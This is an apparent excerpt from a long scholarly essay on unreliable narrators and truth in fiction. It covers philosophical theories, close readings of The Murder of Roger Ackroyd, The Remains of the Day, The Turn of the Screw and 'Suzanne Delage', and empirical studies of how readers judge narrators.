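Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, found a puzzle in a song about an Australian stockman. The singer says he is called Ugly Dave, boasts of his riding, whipping, branding and shearing, and ends up as "duke of every blasted thing". Lewis thought it clear that in the song a man called Ugly Dave tells a pack of lies. The song then contains a fiction within a fiction, because Dave is duke of everything only in the tale he tells. But the singer uses the same words whether he is pretending to be Dave lying or pretending to be Dave telling the truth. If nothing distinguishes the two pretences, there is no inner fiction, and in the song Dave really is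 duke of everything. Lewis was sure that the pretences differ but admitted that he couldn't say how.

In *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, a largely sympathetic defence of Lewis, Manuel García-Carpintero agrees that Dave is lying but objects that the footnote gives no reason for treating him as an exception. He attributes this gap to the idea that storytelling is pretended assertion. If writing fiction is instead its own kind of act, in which an author gives an audience something to imagine, then the correct interpretation of the song determines what is true in it, and the audience is meant to imagine a boaster. That supplies the missing reason, but it relies on a theory of correct interpretation, and philosophers disagree about that too.

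### Currie's inferred author

Currie argued, against Lewis, that truth in a story behaves more like belief than like truth. A person may believe that Holmes has teeth without believing that he has any particular number of them, and may hold two conflicting beliefs without believing everything that follows from the conflict. The same holds for what is true in a story. Currie therefore based his definition on an informed reader who has the text, knows what people in the author's community commonly believed, and mistakes the novel for honest testimony. A statement is true in the novel if this reader could reasonably infer that the author believed it.

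Real readers know they are reading fiction and draw the same inferences as part of a game of make-believe. They assume that the author's beliefs are conventional unless the text indicates otherwise. This solves the viper case, because if Conan Doyle had thought Holmes was wrong, he would surely have said so. It should also solve Kurt's case, because his novel would show that he doesn't share the common belief about Shlomi.

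When a narrator is unreliable, what is true in the story depends on the beliefs of a second teller behind the narrator. Currie's example is Charles Kinbote, who narrates much of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* and whose beliefs often differ from the truth of the story. Readers attribute to the book a second, unobtrusive teller, who gives Kinbote words that signal scepticism about what he says. In *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), Currie called such a teller the fictional author, whom readers imagine as knowing the events. The farmhand's story can be read the same way. He gains nothing by mentioning the coat at his sister's, so a reader asks what the teller behind him believed about Tuesday night, and the obvious answer is that the door was unlocked.

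The real author's private intentions don't affect what is true in a story. If Conan Doyle had secretly planned a last story that revealed Holmes as a Martian, but had never written it, Holmes would still be human, even if Conan Doyle's letters proved the plan. No informed reader could have inferred from the existing stories that he was a Martian. Currie's author resembles Booth's implied author in this respect and has the same weakness, since two careful readers can disagree about what he believes.

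Readers also make some inferences from outside the make-believe. A reader of detective novels may suspect Christie's doctor in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* because he is the last person anyone would suspect. Currie points out that this would be a ridiculous way to reason about a report of real events, and concludes that readers combine make-believe with judgements about the book as a book. García-Carpintero makes a related point with Julio Cortázar's story "Continuity of Parks", in which a man reads a novel about a murder and turns out to be its victim. Readers grasp this by noticing that the two plots resemble each other, considering the title, and working out what Cortázar wants them to imagine, not by imagining someone who knows of these events and reports them.

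### Films without a narrator

Films make it harder to treat what is true in a story as a matter of trusting its teller. A flashback in Alfred Hitchcock's *Stage Fright* shows events that never happened, but the audience can blame Johnny, the character telling the lie. Other films mislead the audience even though no character lies and each shot is accurate. Suppose a film cuts from a burning shop to a man asleep in his armchair. When the police arrest the man, the audience thinks he is innocent. On a second viewing, someone notices that the clock over the armchair is an hour ahead of the clock in the shop, so he could have set the fire before he fell asleep.

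Currie argued in *Unreliability refigured* (1995) that following a narrative, in print or on film, essentially means inferring somebody's intentions. A film without a narrator can then be unreliable if its inferred maker intended it to suggest one story on the surface but left better evidence for another. In an interview published in Czech as *Imaginace a mentální stavy v diváckém rozumění filmové fikci* (2003), he defended this kind of inference against the film scholar David Bordwell, who thought that a film needs no such agent behind it. Currie replied that viewers' reactions make no sense unless they think of the film as somebody's work. The agent they imagine need not match the people who made it. Michael Powell and Emeric Pressburger quarrelled and eventually parted, yet their films seem to come from a single personality.

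The philosopher Emar Maier disagrees about film. According to the summary in Schlöder's *Unreliable Narration and Dual Perspective* (2022), Maier holds that an unreliable narrator must, with a few exceptions, be a first-person narrator, because an impersonal one has no individual perspective that could be mistaken. He concludes that most film versions of unreliably narrated novels are not themselves unreliably narrated. On his view, the film about the fire has no unreliable narrator, while on Currie's it is an unreliable narrative. Both can be right, because Maier classifies narrators and Currie classifies works. Köppe and Kindt also allow for unreliable narration in works without a narrator.

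### Revising the narrator's claims

Maier and Semeijn set out to describe how a reader works out the facts of a story from a doubtful text. Their starting point is the common ground, which is everything the reader thinks that she, the author and the other readers all accept and know the others accept. When she opens a novel, she makes a temporary copy of this common ground, adds each new sentence to the copy, and removes whatever no longer fits. When she finishes the book, she remembers the result as what is true in the story, separately from her beliefs about the real world.

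To work out what is true in a story, a reader starts with a copy of her own beliefs about the world and removes those that conflict with the text. Which ones she removes depends on how firmly she holds each. Maier and Semeijn borrow this idea from logical theories of belief revision, in which a person who meets a contradiction gives up as few beliefs as possible, starting with those that matter least. Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* begins with a Martian named Smith, which contradicts the reader's belief that nobody lives on Mars. Because the narration is impersonal, she ranks Heinlein's sentences above her scientific knowledge and removes that belief from her copy.

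A first-person narrator can be wrong about what happens in the story. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck reports that the widow Douglas lowers her head before supper and will "grumble a little over the victuals". The reader knows that people in nineteenth-century Missouri who bowed their heads and mumbled before a meal were praying, and trusts this knowledge over Huck's report. The reader therefore rejects the claim that the widow was grumbling, but still accepts that she was mumbling and that Huck took it for grumbling. From the mumbling and the background knowledge, the reader infers that the widow was praying, which Twain never states.

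Shared background knowledge is easier to disrupt in a conversation. Suppose a friend says that Maxine, whom you know to be devoted to animals, beats her donkey. You may still think that Maxine loves animals, but you can no longer treat that as something you both accept. The reader of *Huckleberry Finn* shares common ground with Twain, not with Huck, so Huck's mistake doesn't change it.

The ranking also varies with genre. Maier and Semeijn imagine a sentence in *A Christmas Carol* that calls London the capital of France. Readers would blame the narrator for the error, because they expect Dickens to respect geography, but they don't blame the narrator for the ghosts. In a Sherlock Holmes novel, either the geographical error or a ghost would make them suspect that Watson was mistaken or hallucinating.

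Their method also applies to bad judgements, whereas it was unclear whether the accuracy test did. In a very short story called "Fish Tank", a girl pours bleach into her father's aquarium to get back at him, and the text adds, "Good thing that she did". Many readers refuse to accept this as true even in the story. The story has shown no sign of a narrator, but these readers now imagine one and attribute the opinion to him. If they attributed it to the author instead, they could no longer assume that author and reader agree about killing animals, so they could not conclude that the girl did wrong in the story.

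The method alone can't settle the farmhand's story. He says that he locked the door on Tuesday and that the key had been elsewhere since Sunday. Dropping either claim restores consistency, but both come from the same doubtful witness, so a ranking that puts all his claims on one level gives no reason to drop one rather than the other. Readers drop the claim about the lock because it protects him and the one about the key doesn't. Maier and Semeijn's system can represent that preference as a finer ranking, but it doesn't explain where the preference comes from. It also doesn't distinguish narrators who lie from narrators who are mistaken, because it records only that a narrator treats something as true.

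Giving too much weight to similarity with the real world causes the opposite mistake of rejecting what a reliable narrator says. In Graham Priest's story "Sylvan's Box", the narrator opens a box that is completely empty and also has a wooden figurine fixed to its base. Some philosophers conclude that he must be wrong. Badura and Berto object that he checks the box by touch, a colleague confirms what he saw, and everything else in the story is normal. Many of Stephen King's stories also begin realistically, and that alone is no reason to call their narrators insane. Badura and Berto's theory allows worlds where impossible things happen, so the contradiction can be true in the story. However, it covers only reliable narrators and assumes that narrators are reliable by default.

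### Stories that leave the truth open

Every story leaves details open. Conan Doyle never gives Inspector Lestrade's blood type, and Lewis thought it absurd to suppose the question has an answer. On his account, a story corresponds to many worlds. Lestrade has type O blood in some of them and not in others, so it is neither true in the stories that he has type O nor true that he doesn't. The same goes for whether the farmhand forgot the henhouse or was too lazy to walk there.

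Lewis treated contradictions separately. Conan Doyle puts Watson's only war wound in the shoulder in one passage and in the leg in another. Lewis divided such a story into consistent parts. He first proposed that a statement is true in the story if it is true in every part, which he later called the method of intersection. By 1983 he preferred the method of union, which requires a statement to be true in at least one part. It is then true that the wound was in the shoulder and true that it was in the leg, but not true that it was in both. Currie objected that if Conan Doyle mentions the leg several times and the shoulder once, the shoulder is a slip and the wound is in the leg. Union would work even worse for the farmhand, since it would make it true that he locked the door.

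Uncertainty over a whole plot is more serious. Currie explains it well by comparing truth in a story to belief. Someone can believe that one of two things happened without believing either in particular. Likewise, it can be true in *The Turn of the Screw* that the governess has either lost her mind or seen ghosts, without either being true in particular. Objective standards for attributing beliefs to an author rule out many readings but don't always leave only one. Currie adds that when several remain, no hidden fact about the story decides between them, and a letter from James saying what he had intended wouldn't either.

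García-Carpintero distinguishes open plots from details that a story simply omits, such as Lestrade's blood type. Viewers of Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* may properly imagine that Deckard, the hero, is an artificial human, or that he isn't. García-Carpintero considers both interpretations correct and uses Lewis's method of union to represent them. He thinks intersection fits Lestrade's blood type better, because the audience isn't supposed to imagine any answer. Which method suits a work depends on how to interpret it correctly.

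Maier and Semeijn's procedure produces one consistent account at a time. A reader who gives the assumption that there are no ghosts priority over the governess's reports will conclude that she is mistaken, while a reader who ranks that assumption lower will conclude that the ghosts are real. Neither account captures James's ambiguity, and the theory would have to keep both to represent it.

In *Fictional Reality*, Blumberg and Holguín (2024) reject open truth. They argue that every meaningful question about a story has an answer, even how many hairs Holmes has on his head. Without such answers, they think, we can't explain how people judge reports of what someone believes or hopes about a fictional character. If they are right, the governess either saw ghosts or didn't, and a reader who finds the evidence balanced doesn't know which, whereas Currie holds that there is no answer to know.

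## Evidence from close reading: four narrators

Some authors eventually confirm a suspicious reader's guess, and others never do. Agatha Christie's doctor confesses, Kazuo Ishiguro's butler admits part of what he has kept back, and Henry James's governess stands by her account. Gene Wolfe's narrator may have something to confess without knowing it.

### Dr Sheppard's ten minutes

James Sheppard, the village doctor who narrates *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), dines with Ackroyd on the night of the murder and describes the evening in the fourth chapter (*Dinner at Fernly* in the Standard Ebooks edition). Ackroyd takes him into the study and tells him that Mrs Ferrars, whom he meant to marry, had poisoned her husband, paid a blackmailer, and killed herself. Parker, the butler, brings in a letter she posted before she died. Ackroyd reads the opening aloud and stops before the page that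 names the blackmailer. Sheppard urges him to go on, but Ackroyd refuses.

Sheppard next writes, "The letter had been brought in at twenty minutes to nine." He says he left at "just on ten minutes to nine", with the letter still unread, and that he stopped at the door, looked back and wondered whether he had left anything undone.

Sheppard is the blackmailer, and he stabbed Ackroyd before he reached the door. Everything in the passage is accurate. He gives the times only after he has described the argument over the letter, so a reader takes them as a summary and assumes the argument lasted ten minutes. In the last chapter, *Apologia*, he quotes the passage with an author's pride. He asks whether anyone would have wondered about "that blank ten minutes" if he had put a row of stars after the first sentence.

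He uses the same method throughout the book.

| What Sheppard writes | What a first-time reader supposes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| He looked back, wondering if he had left anything undone. | He was worried about his friend. | He was checking that a dictaphone was in place to play Ackroyd's voice at half past nine, and that an armchair hid it. |
| He told Ackroyd that he had latched the study window. | The window was latched. | He left it unlatched so that he could climb back in. |
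| He recalled Ralph Paton, Ackroyd's stepson, with his head close to Mrs Ferrars's, and felt anxious. | He feared that Paton was the blackmailer. | He feared that she had told Paton who the blackmailer was. |
| He answered the telephone at a quarter past ten and shouted to his sister that Parker had found Ackroyd murdered. | Parker rang. | A ship's steward rang about an errand that Sheppard had given him. |
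| Beside the body, he "did what little had to be done". | He did a doctor's duty. | He put the dictaphone in his bag and pushed the chair back. |

Sheppard tells his lies aloud, to other characters, and as narrator he accurately reports telling them. He never writes that he latched the window, only that he said so. He gives only his own half of the telephone call. Later, when Paton has disappeared and Paton's wife asks after him, Sheppard replies that he has no idea where Paton is "at the present moment" (Project Gutenberg text). Sheppard had hidden Paton, but Christie's detective, Hercule Poirot, has since moved him, and Poirot says of the reply, "That is true enough."

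A first-time reader could have caught Sheppard by comparing the times he gives with the length of his walk. He leaves the house at ten to nine and hears the church clock strike nine as he passes the lodge gates. In the unmasking scene, the subject of *Time, Clues, and Alibis*, Poirot says that this walk takes five minutes and that nobody would dawdle on a chilly night. In this second ten-minute gap, after the murder, Sheppard climbed back through the window and locked the study door from inside. Poirot adds that everyone had only Sheppard's word that the window was latched. Later that evening, Sheppard also mentions that he gave his sister a "slightly fictitious account" of events.

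But a reader also had good evidence that Sheppard was innocent. Two men heard Ackroyd's voice in the study at half past nine, and his niece Flora said that she saw him alive at a quarter to ten, when Sheppard was at home with his sister. In the solution, the voice was a recording, and Flora lied to hide that she had been taking money from her uncle's room.

This is as firm an answer as fiction offers, since the detective's reasoning and the murderer's confession agree. Even so, the French critic Pierre Bayard argued in *Who Killed Roger Ackroyd?* (1998) that Poirot was wrong and that Sheppard took the blame to protect his sister, the real murderer. A reader looking for signs that the confession is false could point to the last chapter, where Sheppard quotes his own passage and "the letter had been brought in" becomes "the letters were brought in". Christie probably misremembered the line.

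### Stevens and the handkerchief

Stevens, the narrator of Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), is an English butler on a motoring trip in 1956. He is going to see Miss Kenton, the housekeeper at Darlington Hall before the war, and he says his reason is professional because the house is short of staff. For most of the book he doesn't say that he loved her, that his father's death hurt him, or that he gave his best years to an employer who worked for an understanding with Nazi Germany, but he describes the events of his life fully enough for a reader to see all of this.

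The best evidence is what other people say to Stevens, which he quotes. On the night his father dies upstairs, he keeps serving port to Lord Darlington's conference guests. One of them asks if he is all right, and then Darlington tells him, "You look as though you're crying." Stevens wipes his face with a handkerchief and blames the strains of a hard day. He has not mentioned tears, and the reader learns of them only because he reports dialogue so carefully. He says he looks back on that evening with "a large sense of triumph".

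Stevens's memory of standing outside Miss Kenton's door, sure that she was crying, is subtler. He first places it after her aunt's death, but many pages later decides that it belongs to the evening when she told him she had accepted another man's proposal. The correction suggests that he has kept returning to the scene, and the earlier date spared him from asking whether she was crying over him. He also keeps rereading her recent letter. At first he thinks it shows a wish to return to Darlington Hall, but later he concedes that he may have read too much into it.

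All this could be read as only professional reserve. Stevens believes that a great butler never lets his feelings show, so he may know exactly what he feels and decline to write it down. James Phelan and Mary Patricia Martin raised this problem in "The Lessons of 'Weymouth'" (1999), the essay that introduced the six types of unreliability. When Stevens gives staffing as his reason for the trip, he is underreporting if he knows he has another reason and underinterpreting if he doesn't, but his words are the same either way.

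At the end of the novel, Miss Kenton, long married, tells Stevens that she has sometimes thought about the life she might have had with him, and he admits to the reader that his heart was breaking at that moment. Two days later, on the pier at Weymouth, he weeps in front of a stranger. The admission confirms that he loved her in 1956 and makes it very likely that he did in the 1930s, but it doesn't establish when he knew.

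Daniel Schwarz thought Stevens was imperceptive, not unreliable, and described him as "historically deaf to his implications rather than untruthful". The novel partly supports this. Stevens twice denies to strangers that he worked for Lord Darlington, but he tells the reader about both denials and tries to explain them. He seldom gets a public fact wrong. Still, the reader has to correct his account of why he is making the journey and of what he felt on the night his father died, and whether he was deaf or evasive makes little difference to that task. Shen observes in *Unreliability* that a narrator's reliability can change during the telling. Stevens becomes more reliable as he drives west.

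### The governess at Bly

In James's *The Turn of the Screw* (1898), a young governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, in a country house called Bly. Their uncle, a handsome bachelor in London, has hired her on condition that she never trouble him. She sees a strange man on a tower and later a woman across a lake. She concludes that they are the ghosts of Peter Quint, the uncle's valet, and Miss Jessel, the previous governess, and that they have come for the children. In the last scene Miles dies in her arms.

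The American critic Edmund Wilson argued in "The Ambiguity of Henry James" (1934) that the ghosts are hallucinations and that the governess suffers from sexual repression. His clues were these:

- Nobody but the governess ever says that they see a ghost. At the lake she points out Miss Jessel to the housekeeper, Mrs Grose, who sees nothing, and to Flora, who denies seeing anything.
- She is infatuated with the uncle, and the man appears on the tower just as she is imagining that someone like him might come into view.
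- The settings suit a Freudian reading. The male figure stands on a tower and the female beside a lake, where Flora is pushing a stick into a hole in a flat piece of wood.

The third clue is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already accept Freud. The first two are stronger, though a ghost may be able to choose who sees it.

The main objection to reading Quint's ghost as a hallucination is that it resembles a particular dead man whom the governess has never met or heard of. She describes the figure to Mrs Grose in detail, including his red hair, his odd whiskers and clothes that seem not to be his own, and Mrs Grose at once names Quint. Wilson saw this problem and pointed out that Mrs Grose had earlier let slip that some man at Bly liked his women young and pretty. He suggested that the governess built a coarser version of the uncle around this hint, which explains the borrowed clothes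 better than it explains the red hair. The critic A. J. A. Waldock pressed the objection against Wilson in 1947.

Wilson changed his mind twice. James's notebooks, published in 1947, showed that the story began with an anecdote from the Archbishop of Canterbury about dead servants who haunt children, and Wilson conceded that James had consciously meant to write about real ghosts. He then proposed that James had deceived himself about his governess. In 1957 John Silver pointed out a remark the governess makes just before she describes the man. Mrs Grose asks if he could be someone from the village, and the governess replies that he isn't, because she "made sure". If she had asked in the village, someone could have told her what Quint looked like. Two years later Wilson returned to his first view, that James had known what he was doing.

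Silver's point shows why no passage settles the dispute. The remark makes it possible, but not certain, that the governess had heard a description of Quint. A believer in the ghosts can answer that she would hardly have asked Mrs Grose who the man was if she already knew. Flora's shocking language after the scene at the lake persuades Mrs Grose that the haunting is real, but a frightened child who had grown up around Quint could have learned such language from him while he was alive. When the governess presses Miles to name whoever is at the window, he answers, "Peter Quint—you devil!" He may be calling Quint a devil, which would suggest that he knows about the ghost, or he may be calling the governess one.

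The reader learns all of this, including Mrs Grose's recognition of Quint, from the governess's own manuscript. The only outside witness to her character is Douglas, who introduces the manuscript years later. He admired her, and on Wilson's reading he may simply have been in love with her. James's 1908 preface is no more help, because in it he vouches for her clear record of strange events but not for "her explanation of them, a different matter". In 1977 Shlomith Rimmon (later Rimmon-Kenan) argued that the story's clues support two mutually exclusive readings. That seems right, at least for the passages the two sides have relied on most.

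### "Suzanne Delage"

Readers of Wolfe's "Suzanne Delage" (1980), a story of about 2,200 words, disagree about whether anything in it needs explaining. The narrator, a retired man who has lived all his life in one American town, has read in a book that every man has had one extraordinary experience and has forgotten it. He searches his memory and finds only a small oddity. He has never met a woman named Suzanne Delage, although they went to the same high school and their mothers were close friends.

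He looks her up in his yearbooks. Two of the four are lost, and the class photographs are missing from one of the others. The remaining one lists her among pupils "unable to be photographed" during an epidemic. The story ends with his memory of a lovely girl of about fifteen, with black hair and milky skin, who had passed him in the street a few days earlier. The friend he was with told him she was the image of her mother, Suzanne Delage.

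Gwern Branwen argues in *Interpreting ‘Suzanne Delage’ as Dracula* that Wolfe inverted the plot of Bram Stoker's novel. On this reading, a vampire comes to New England and nobody stops him. He takes Suzanne, the narrator's sweetheart, hypnotises the narrator into forgetting her, and has the evidence destroyed. The girl in the street is Suzanne, who has not aged.

| Clue | Branwen's inference | A plainer explanation |
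|---|---|---|
| The class photographs are missing. | They would have shown a gap where Suzanne stood. | The narrator seems to recall that someone cut them up for individual portraits, and his own is missing too. |
| Suzanne was "unable to be photographed". | Cameras can't record a vampire, and the epidemic hid the attacks. | She had influenza. |
| The two mothers' trips to hunt for antique quilts exhausted his mother, yet she was soon eager to go again. | A vampire was drinking her blood and had her in his power. | She was a keen collector. |
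| A widow across the street would have become his mother's enemy if she had invited Mrs Delage to the house. | A vampire can't enter a house uninvited. | Neighbours quarrel. |
| The friend can't think of the girl's name. | Hypnosis has clouded her mind. | People forget names. |

Readers had suspected vampires for years, but the usual objection was that the girl walks about in daylight. Branwen answers it well, since Stoker's Dracula can too, and sunlight became fatal to vampires only in later fiction. He also notes that the narrator alludes to the scene in *Hamlet* that Stoker's hero quotes early in *Dracula*, and argues that this can't be a coincidence. But the narrator alludes to the line about there being more things in heaven and earth, which the narrator himself calls hackneyed and any writer of a strange tale might use.

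Branwen also looks for evidence in *Edges*, the anthology where the story first appeared, because he thinks Wolfe compressed it so far that nobody could work out the plot from the text alone. One of the anthology's editors, Virginia Kidd, introduced the story as "a den of iniquities", which would be an odd description of a tale in which nothing happens. A phrase on the cover, "a sweetheart forever lost", also seems to him to describe the story, and if so the narrator must have forgotten a sweetheart. The argument from the cover is weak, because Branwen grants that the phrase clearly fits another story in the book. By his own matching, the cover has eleven descriptions for thirteen stories, so Wolfe's may not have had one.

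Gerry Quinn believes the narrator on every point of fact. In Quinn (2010), *Suzanne Delage redux*, a post to a mailing list for Wolfe's readers, he proposes that Wolfe inverted the romance novel. In the story, as he reads it, each of us has one person made for us, and by a perverse chance this man never met his. Quinn's evidence is the narrator's description of his life as pleasant but dull and perhaps lonely, his two boring marriages, and his rapture at the sight of the daughter. On this reading the narrator only underinterprets, because he has found the extraordinary thing in his life but doesn't see what he lost by it. Kidd's "iniquities" count against this reading.

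Branwen collects many other theories. Robert Borski sees Snow White in the girl's colouring, with the widow as the witch and the spoiled yearbooks as the broken mirror. Others propose a pregnancy that the families hushed up, an antique quilt infected with smallpox, or cloning, because a French zoologist named Delage worked on artificial fertilisation. Michael Andre-Driussi discovered that Proust mentions the name Suzanne Delage in passing, and Tadashi Wakashima (2022) takes that to be the whole point of the story. Peter Wright thinks Wolfe imitated the opening of an uncanny tale to disappoint the reader.

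Wolfe, who died in 2019, seems never to have discussed the story in public. Writing about another of his stories, a contributor to the *Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* remarked that nobody can tell interpretation from invention because Wolfe never explained his work. Aramini (2019), in *Does It Mean?*, a dissertation on Wolfe, holds that his puzzles do have answers and that the possible readings narrow once someone sees through the obscurity. Philip Armstrong, who presents a podcast on Wolfe, told Aramini that he doesn't think the books have one correct answer. Branwen predicts that Wolfe owned Leonard Wolf's *The Annotated Dracula* (1975), which somebody could check. Finding it on Wolfe's shelves would support Branwen's reading a little, but Wolfe named Stoker as an influence in interviews and might have owned the book anyway.

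### How clues add up

A clue supports a reading to the extent that it is more likely if the reading is true than if it is false. If five independent clues are each twice as likely when the narrator is hiding something, together they are thirty-two times as likely, because the factors multiply. So several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent and all favour the same reading.

The clues against Sheppard meet both conditions. The length of his walk, the latch that only he checked and the armchair that Parker saw out of place would be unrelated if he were innocent, but his guilt explains all three. In *The Remains of the Day*, Darlington and Miss Kenton notice different things on different occasions, and both contradict the calm Stevens claims. The evidence about the governess is plentiful too, but some of it supports each reading, so the factors largely cancel out.

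The clues in "Suzanne Delage" barely favour one reading over another. A missing photograph is about as likely if there was a hidden pregnancy, or if someone simply cut the picture out, as if Dracula had visited. Branwen was also free to look for a match anywhere in literature, and a search that wide will usually find one. Borski used the same method to match seven details of the story to "Snow White". The *Dracula* reading explains more than its rivals do, although Branwen leaves five points open, including the purpose of the quilts and the widow. A reader could accept all his observations and still think the girl is probably Suzanne's daughter.

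Close reading can't show how often readers work out the truth. Wilson, Branwen and the critics of Ishiguro had read their texts many times and wrote because they had found something, while readers who noticed nothing don't write essays. The *Times Literary Supplement* reviewer of Christie's novel guessed in June 1926 that "very few readers" would solve the mystery, according to the Agatha Christie Wiki's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. To find out how many people suspect Sheppard at the study door, someone would have to stop them on that page and ask.

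## Evidence from readers: reception history and experiments

Researchers have rarely stopped readers partway through a story to ask whether they trust its narrator. Most evidence about real readers comes instead from what critics published about old novels and from experiments in which students read short texts containing doubtful claims.

### Two centuries of opinion about Dr Primrose

*Unreliable Narration and the Historical Variability of Values and Norms* (Vera Nünning, 2004) traces what critics have written about Dr Primrose, the country clergyman who narrates Oliver Goldsmith's *The Vicar of Wakefield* (1766). Until the middle of the twentieth century, critics read the book as a sentimental novel about a good man. In the 1960s and 1970s most read it as a satire on a pompous hypocrite, and in the 1980s and 1990s they disagreed.

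Critics who reached opposite conclusions often relied on the same passages. Primrose writes that as he came home from a journey, his affections flew ahead of him like a frightened bird and hovered round his fireside. William Black, in a book on Goldsmith that was still in print in 1909, thought nobody had described the stillness of night more perfectly. Robert Hopkins, who in 1969 published the first full reading of the novel as satire, called the passage a "deadpan parody of stilted style". When Primrose flies into a rage at the news of his daughter's seduction, his son has to remind him of his religious principles. Hopkins found this funny, but a reader who thinks the outburst natural may find the vicar's later humility more moving because of it.

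Vera Nünning argues that several of the satirical readings depend on twentieth-century assumptions. Hopkins called Primrose a fortune-hunter because he chose his wife on practical grounds and hoped his children would marry well, but most people of his class did the same. Hopkins also detected materialism in the vicar's sermon to his fellow prisoners, calling words such as "dealings", "repaid" and "balance" metaphors of commerce. Nünning replies that in the eighteenth century "commerce" usually meant human exchange, such as the exchange of ideas or letters. This reply is weaker, since "commerce" is Hopkins's word, not one he quotes from the sermon.

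Early critics did notice errors of fact. Primrose says that his father died on the battlefield with Lord Falkland, who was killed in 1643, which would make the vicar over a hundred years old. The critics blamed such errors on Goldsmith, who had admitted in a preface that the book had a hundred faults, and went on trusting Primrose. Yacobi calls this kind of explanation genetic. Readers in any century can see an impossible date, though they may not hold it against the narrator. Smugness is harder to see, because a reader who shares Primrose's ideas about rank and charity won't think him smug.

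Critics' views of Thady, the servant who narrates Maria Edgeworth's *Castle Rackrent*, changed in a similar way. They took him at his word for more than a century and then began to accuse him of cunning. Vera Nünning notes that both narrators lost the critics' trust during the Cold War, and suggests that post-war disillusionment had made people suspicious of professed ideals, especially in Germany. She admits that her sample may exaggerate Germany's part in the change, because German criticism was the easiest for her to obtain.

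The satirical readings may also have multiplied because critics had learned a new method. Booth published *The Rhetoric of Fiction* in 1961, just before the increase, and critics who had learned to look for unreliable narrators were likely to find more of them. Published criticism can't separate these causes, and it provides little evidence about people who read the novel for pleasure. Individuals also departed from the opinion of their time, as the elderly Goethe did in 1829 when he praised the novel's irony.

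Vera Nünning recommends judging a narrator by the values current when the book was written. That would clear Primrose of fortune-hunting, but it wouldn't show whether Goldsmith meant to mock him, since a satirist may disagree with the values of his own time.

### Asking readers whom they trust

Direct studies of readers are few and mostly small. *Trust in Stories* (2025), a study from Tilburg University, used Ryūnosuke Akutagawa's "In a Grove", in which seven people testify about the death of a samurai. The bandit who attacked him claims to have killed him in a fair fight. The samurai, speaking through a medium, says he committed suicide, and his wife contradicts them both. The researcher asked 148 people, mostly undergraduates, to rank the seven speakers by trustworthiness and explain their first and last choices.

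The dead samurai came first most often, with 41 votes. Fifty people put the bandit last, and 47 put the wife last. Many of the reasons had little to do with what the speakers said. Twenty people believed a speaker because they thought victims deserve belief, and 13 trusted the Buddhist priest because of his calling. Twenty-one distrusted the bandit because he was a criminal, although he was confessing to a killing, and people seldom invent a confession that will get them executed. Others looked at how the speakers told their stories but drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some thought a mother's distress guaranteed her honesty, and others thought it would lead her to say anything that protected her daughter.

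The researcher also varied the order of the three main testimonies. Order had no significant effect on whom readers trusted most (p = 0.63), but it did affect whom they trusted least (p = 0.04). Readers distrusted the wife and the bandit more when they spoke early. This result needs repeating, because the test spread about 140 answers over 42 combinations of speaker and order, about three for each. Knowing more authors' names and enjoying hard thinking did not measurably affect readers' choices. Akutagawa never settles who killed the samurai, so the study can measure how readers distribute their trust but not how often they are right.

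Van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues, in *Difficult Empathy*, tested whether first-person narration itself makes readers suspicious. They gave 76 Dutch pupils aged 14 to 18 the first chapter of Knut Hamsun's novel *Hunger*, in which a starving writer wanders through Oslo and lies to strangers for fun. Some pupils read the original, and others read a third-person version of the same events that named the writer Henrik. Pupils who read the third-person version trusted him more but felt no more empathy for him.

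The researchers suggest that readers who see a narrator lie to strangers suspect him of lying to them too, or that an outside narrator lends a character some authority. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the result. It included the statement "I feel that I can trust the narrator completely", and if the pupils who read about Henrik saw the same wording, some of them may have been rating the outside narrator. In their comments, the pupils mostly discussed him as a person, often calling him strange, unpredictable or immoral.

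An experiment with Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart" came closer to asking what readers think really happened. Poe's narrator murders an old man, hides the body under the floorboards, and confesses to the police because he believes he can hear the dead man's heart. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016), in *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, wrote three alternative endings. They replaced the heartbeat with a spreading bloodstain in some versions, and in some they had the police appear to notice the sound or the stain. Each of 68 undergraduates read one version and rated how far they believed the narrator's claims, from 1 (very unbelievable) to 7 (very believable). The median ratings for the sound or the stain were these:

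| The narrator's claim | The police seem to notice | The police notice nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The dead man's heart is beating | 1 | 1 |
| A bloodstain is spreading | 5 | 3 |

The students gave the narrator's claim to be sane a median rating of 1, but most of them accepted that he had killed someone and that the police had come. They judged his claims one at a time, like the reader who believes the nephew about the ice but not about the warm house. They also treated the officers' behaviour as evidence for the bloodstain, even though they knew of that behaviour only from the narrator. Foy and colleagues had expected this of inexperienced readers.

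Readers may have judged the claims largely by common sense. A separate group of students rated the same claims without reading the story, and their ratings correlated strongly with the readers' (r = 0.80 across 12 claims). The experiment also had no version with a sane narrator, so it can't show how much the narrator's madness reduced readers' trust in him.

### Reading speed as a sign of doubt

Asking readers whether a narrator is trustworthy may create a doubt they wouldn't otherwise have had. Psychologists avoid this by timing people as they read each sentence. In a 1993 experiment by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, people read about a woman called Mary who orders a cheeseburger. Those who had read several sentences earlier that Mary was a vegetarian took longer to read the sentence about her order, which suggests that readers compare each new sentence with what they already know about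 the story.

In 2011 the psychologists Sparks and Rapp used this method to test whether readers consider who is speaking. Participants read interviews about life in a small town, in which someone described a neighbour as, for example, messy. The researchers told them beforehand whether this speaker was trustworthy. Another person later described the neighbour either leaving a newspaper on a bus or keeping it until he could throw it away. Readers slowed down when the tidy behaviour contradicted the first description, even if the first speaker was untrustworthy, and even when the researchers had told them to pay attention to trustworthiness. They considered the speaker's trustworthiness only when asked to make a judgement about the neighbour.

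Foy and colleagues used the same method with claims that are hard to believe. In one of their 20 stories, Josh looks for his friend Rodney at a party and finds him staring out of a window. Rodney is sober in one version and has taken a hallucinogenic drug in the other. In both, he says there are wolves in the backyard, and Josh then sees either wolves or a few friends. When Rodney was sober, the 64 readers took about an eighth of a second longer to read the sentence about the friends than the one about the wolves. When he had taken the drug, they read the sentence about the friends about 0.15 seconds faster, apparently because they had already decided that there were no wolves.

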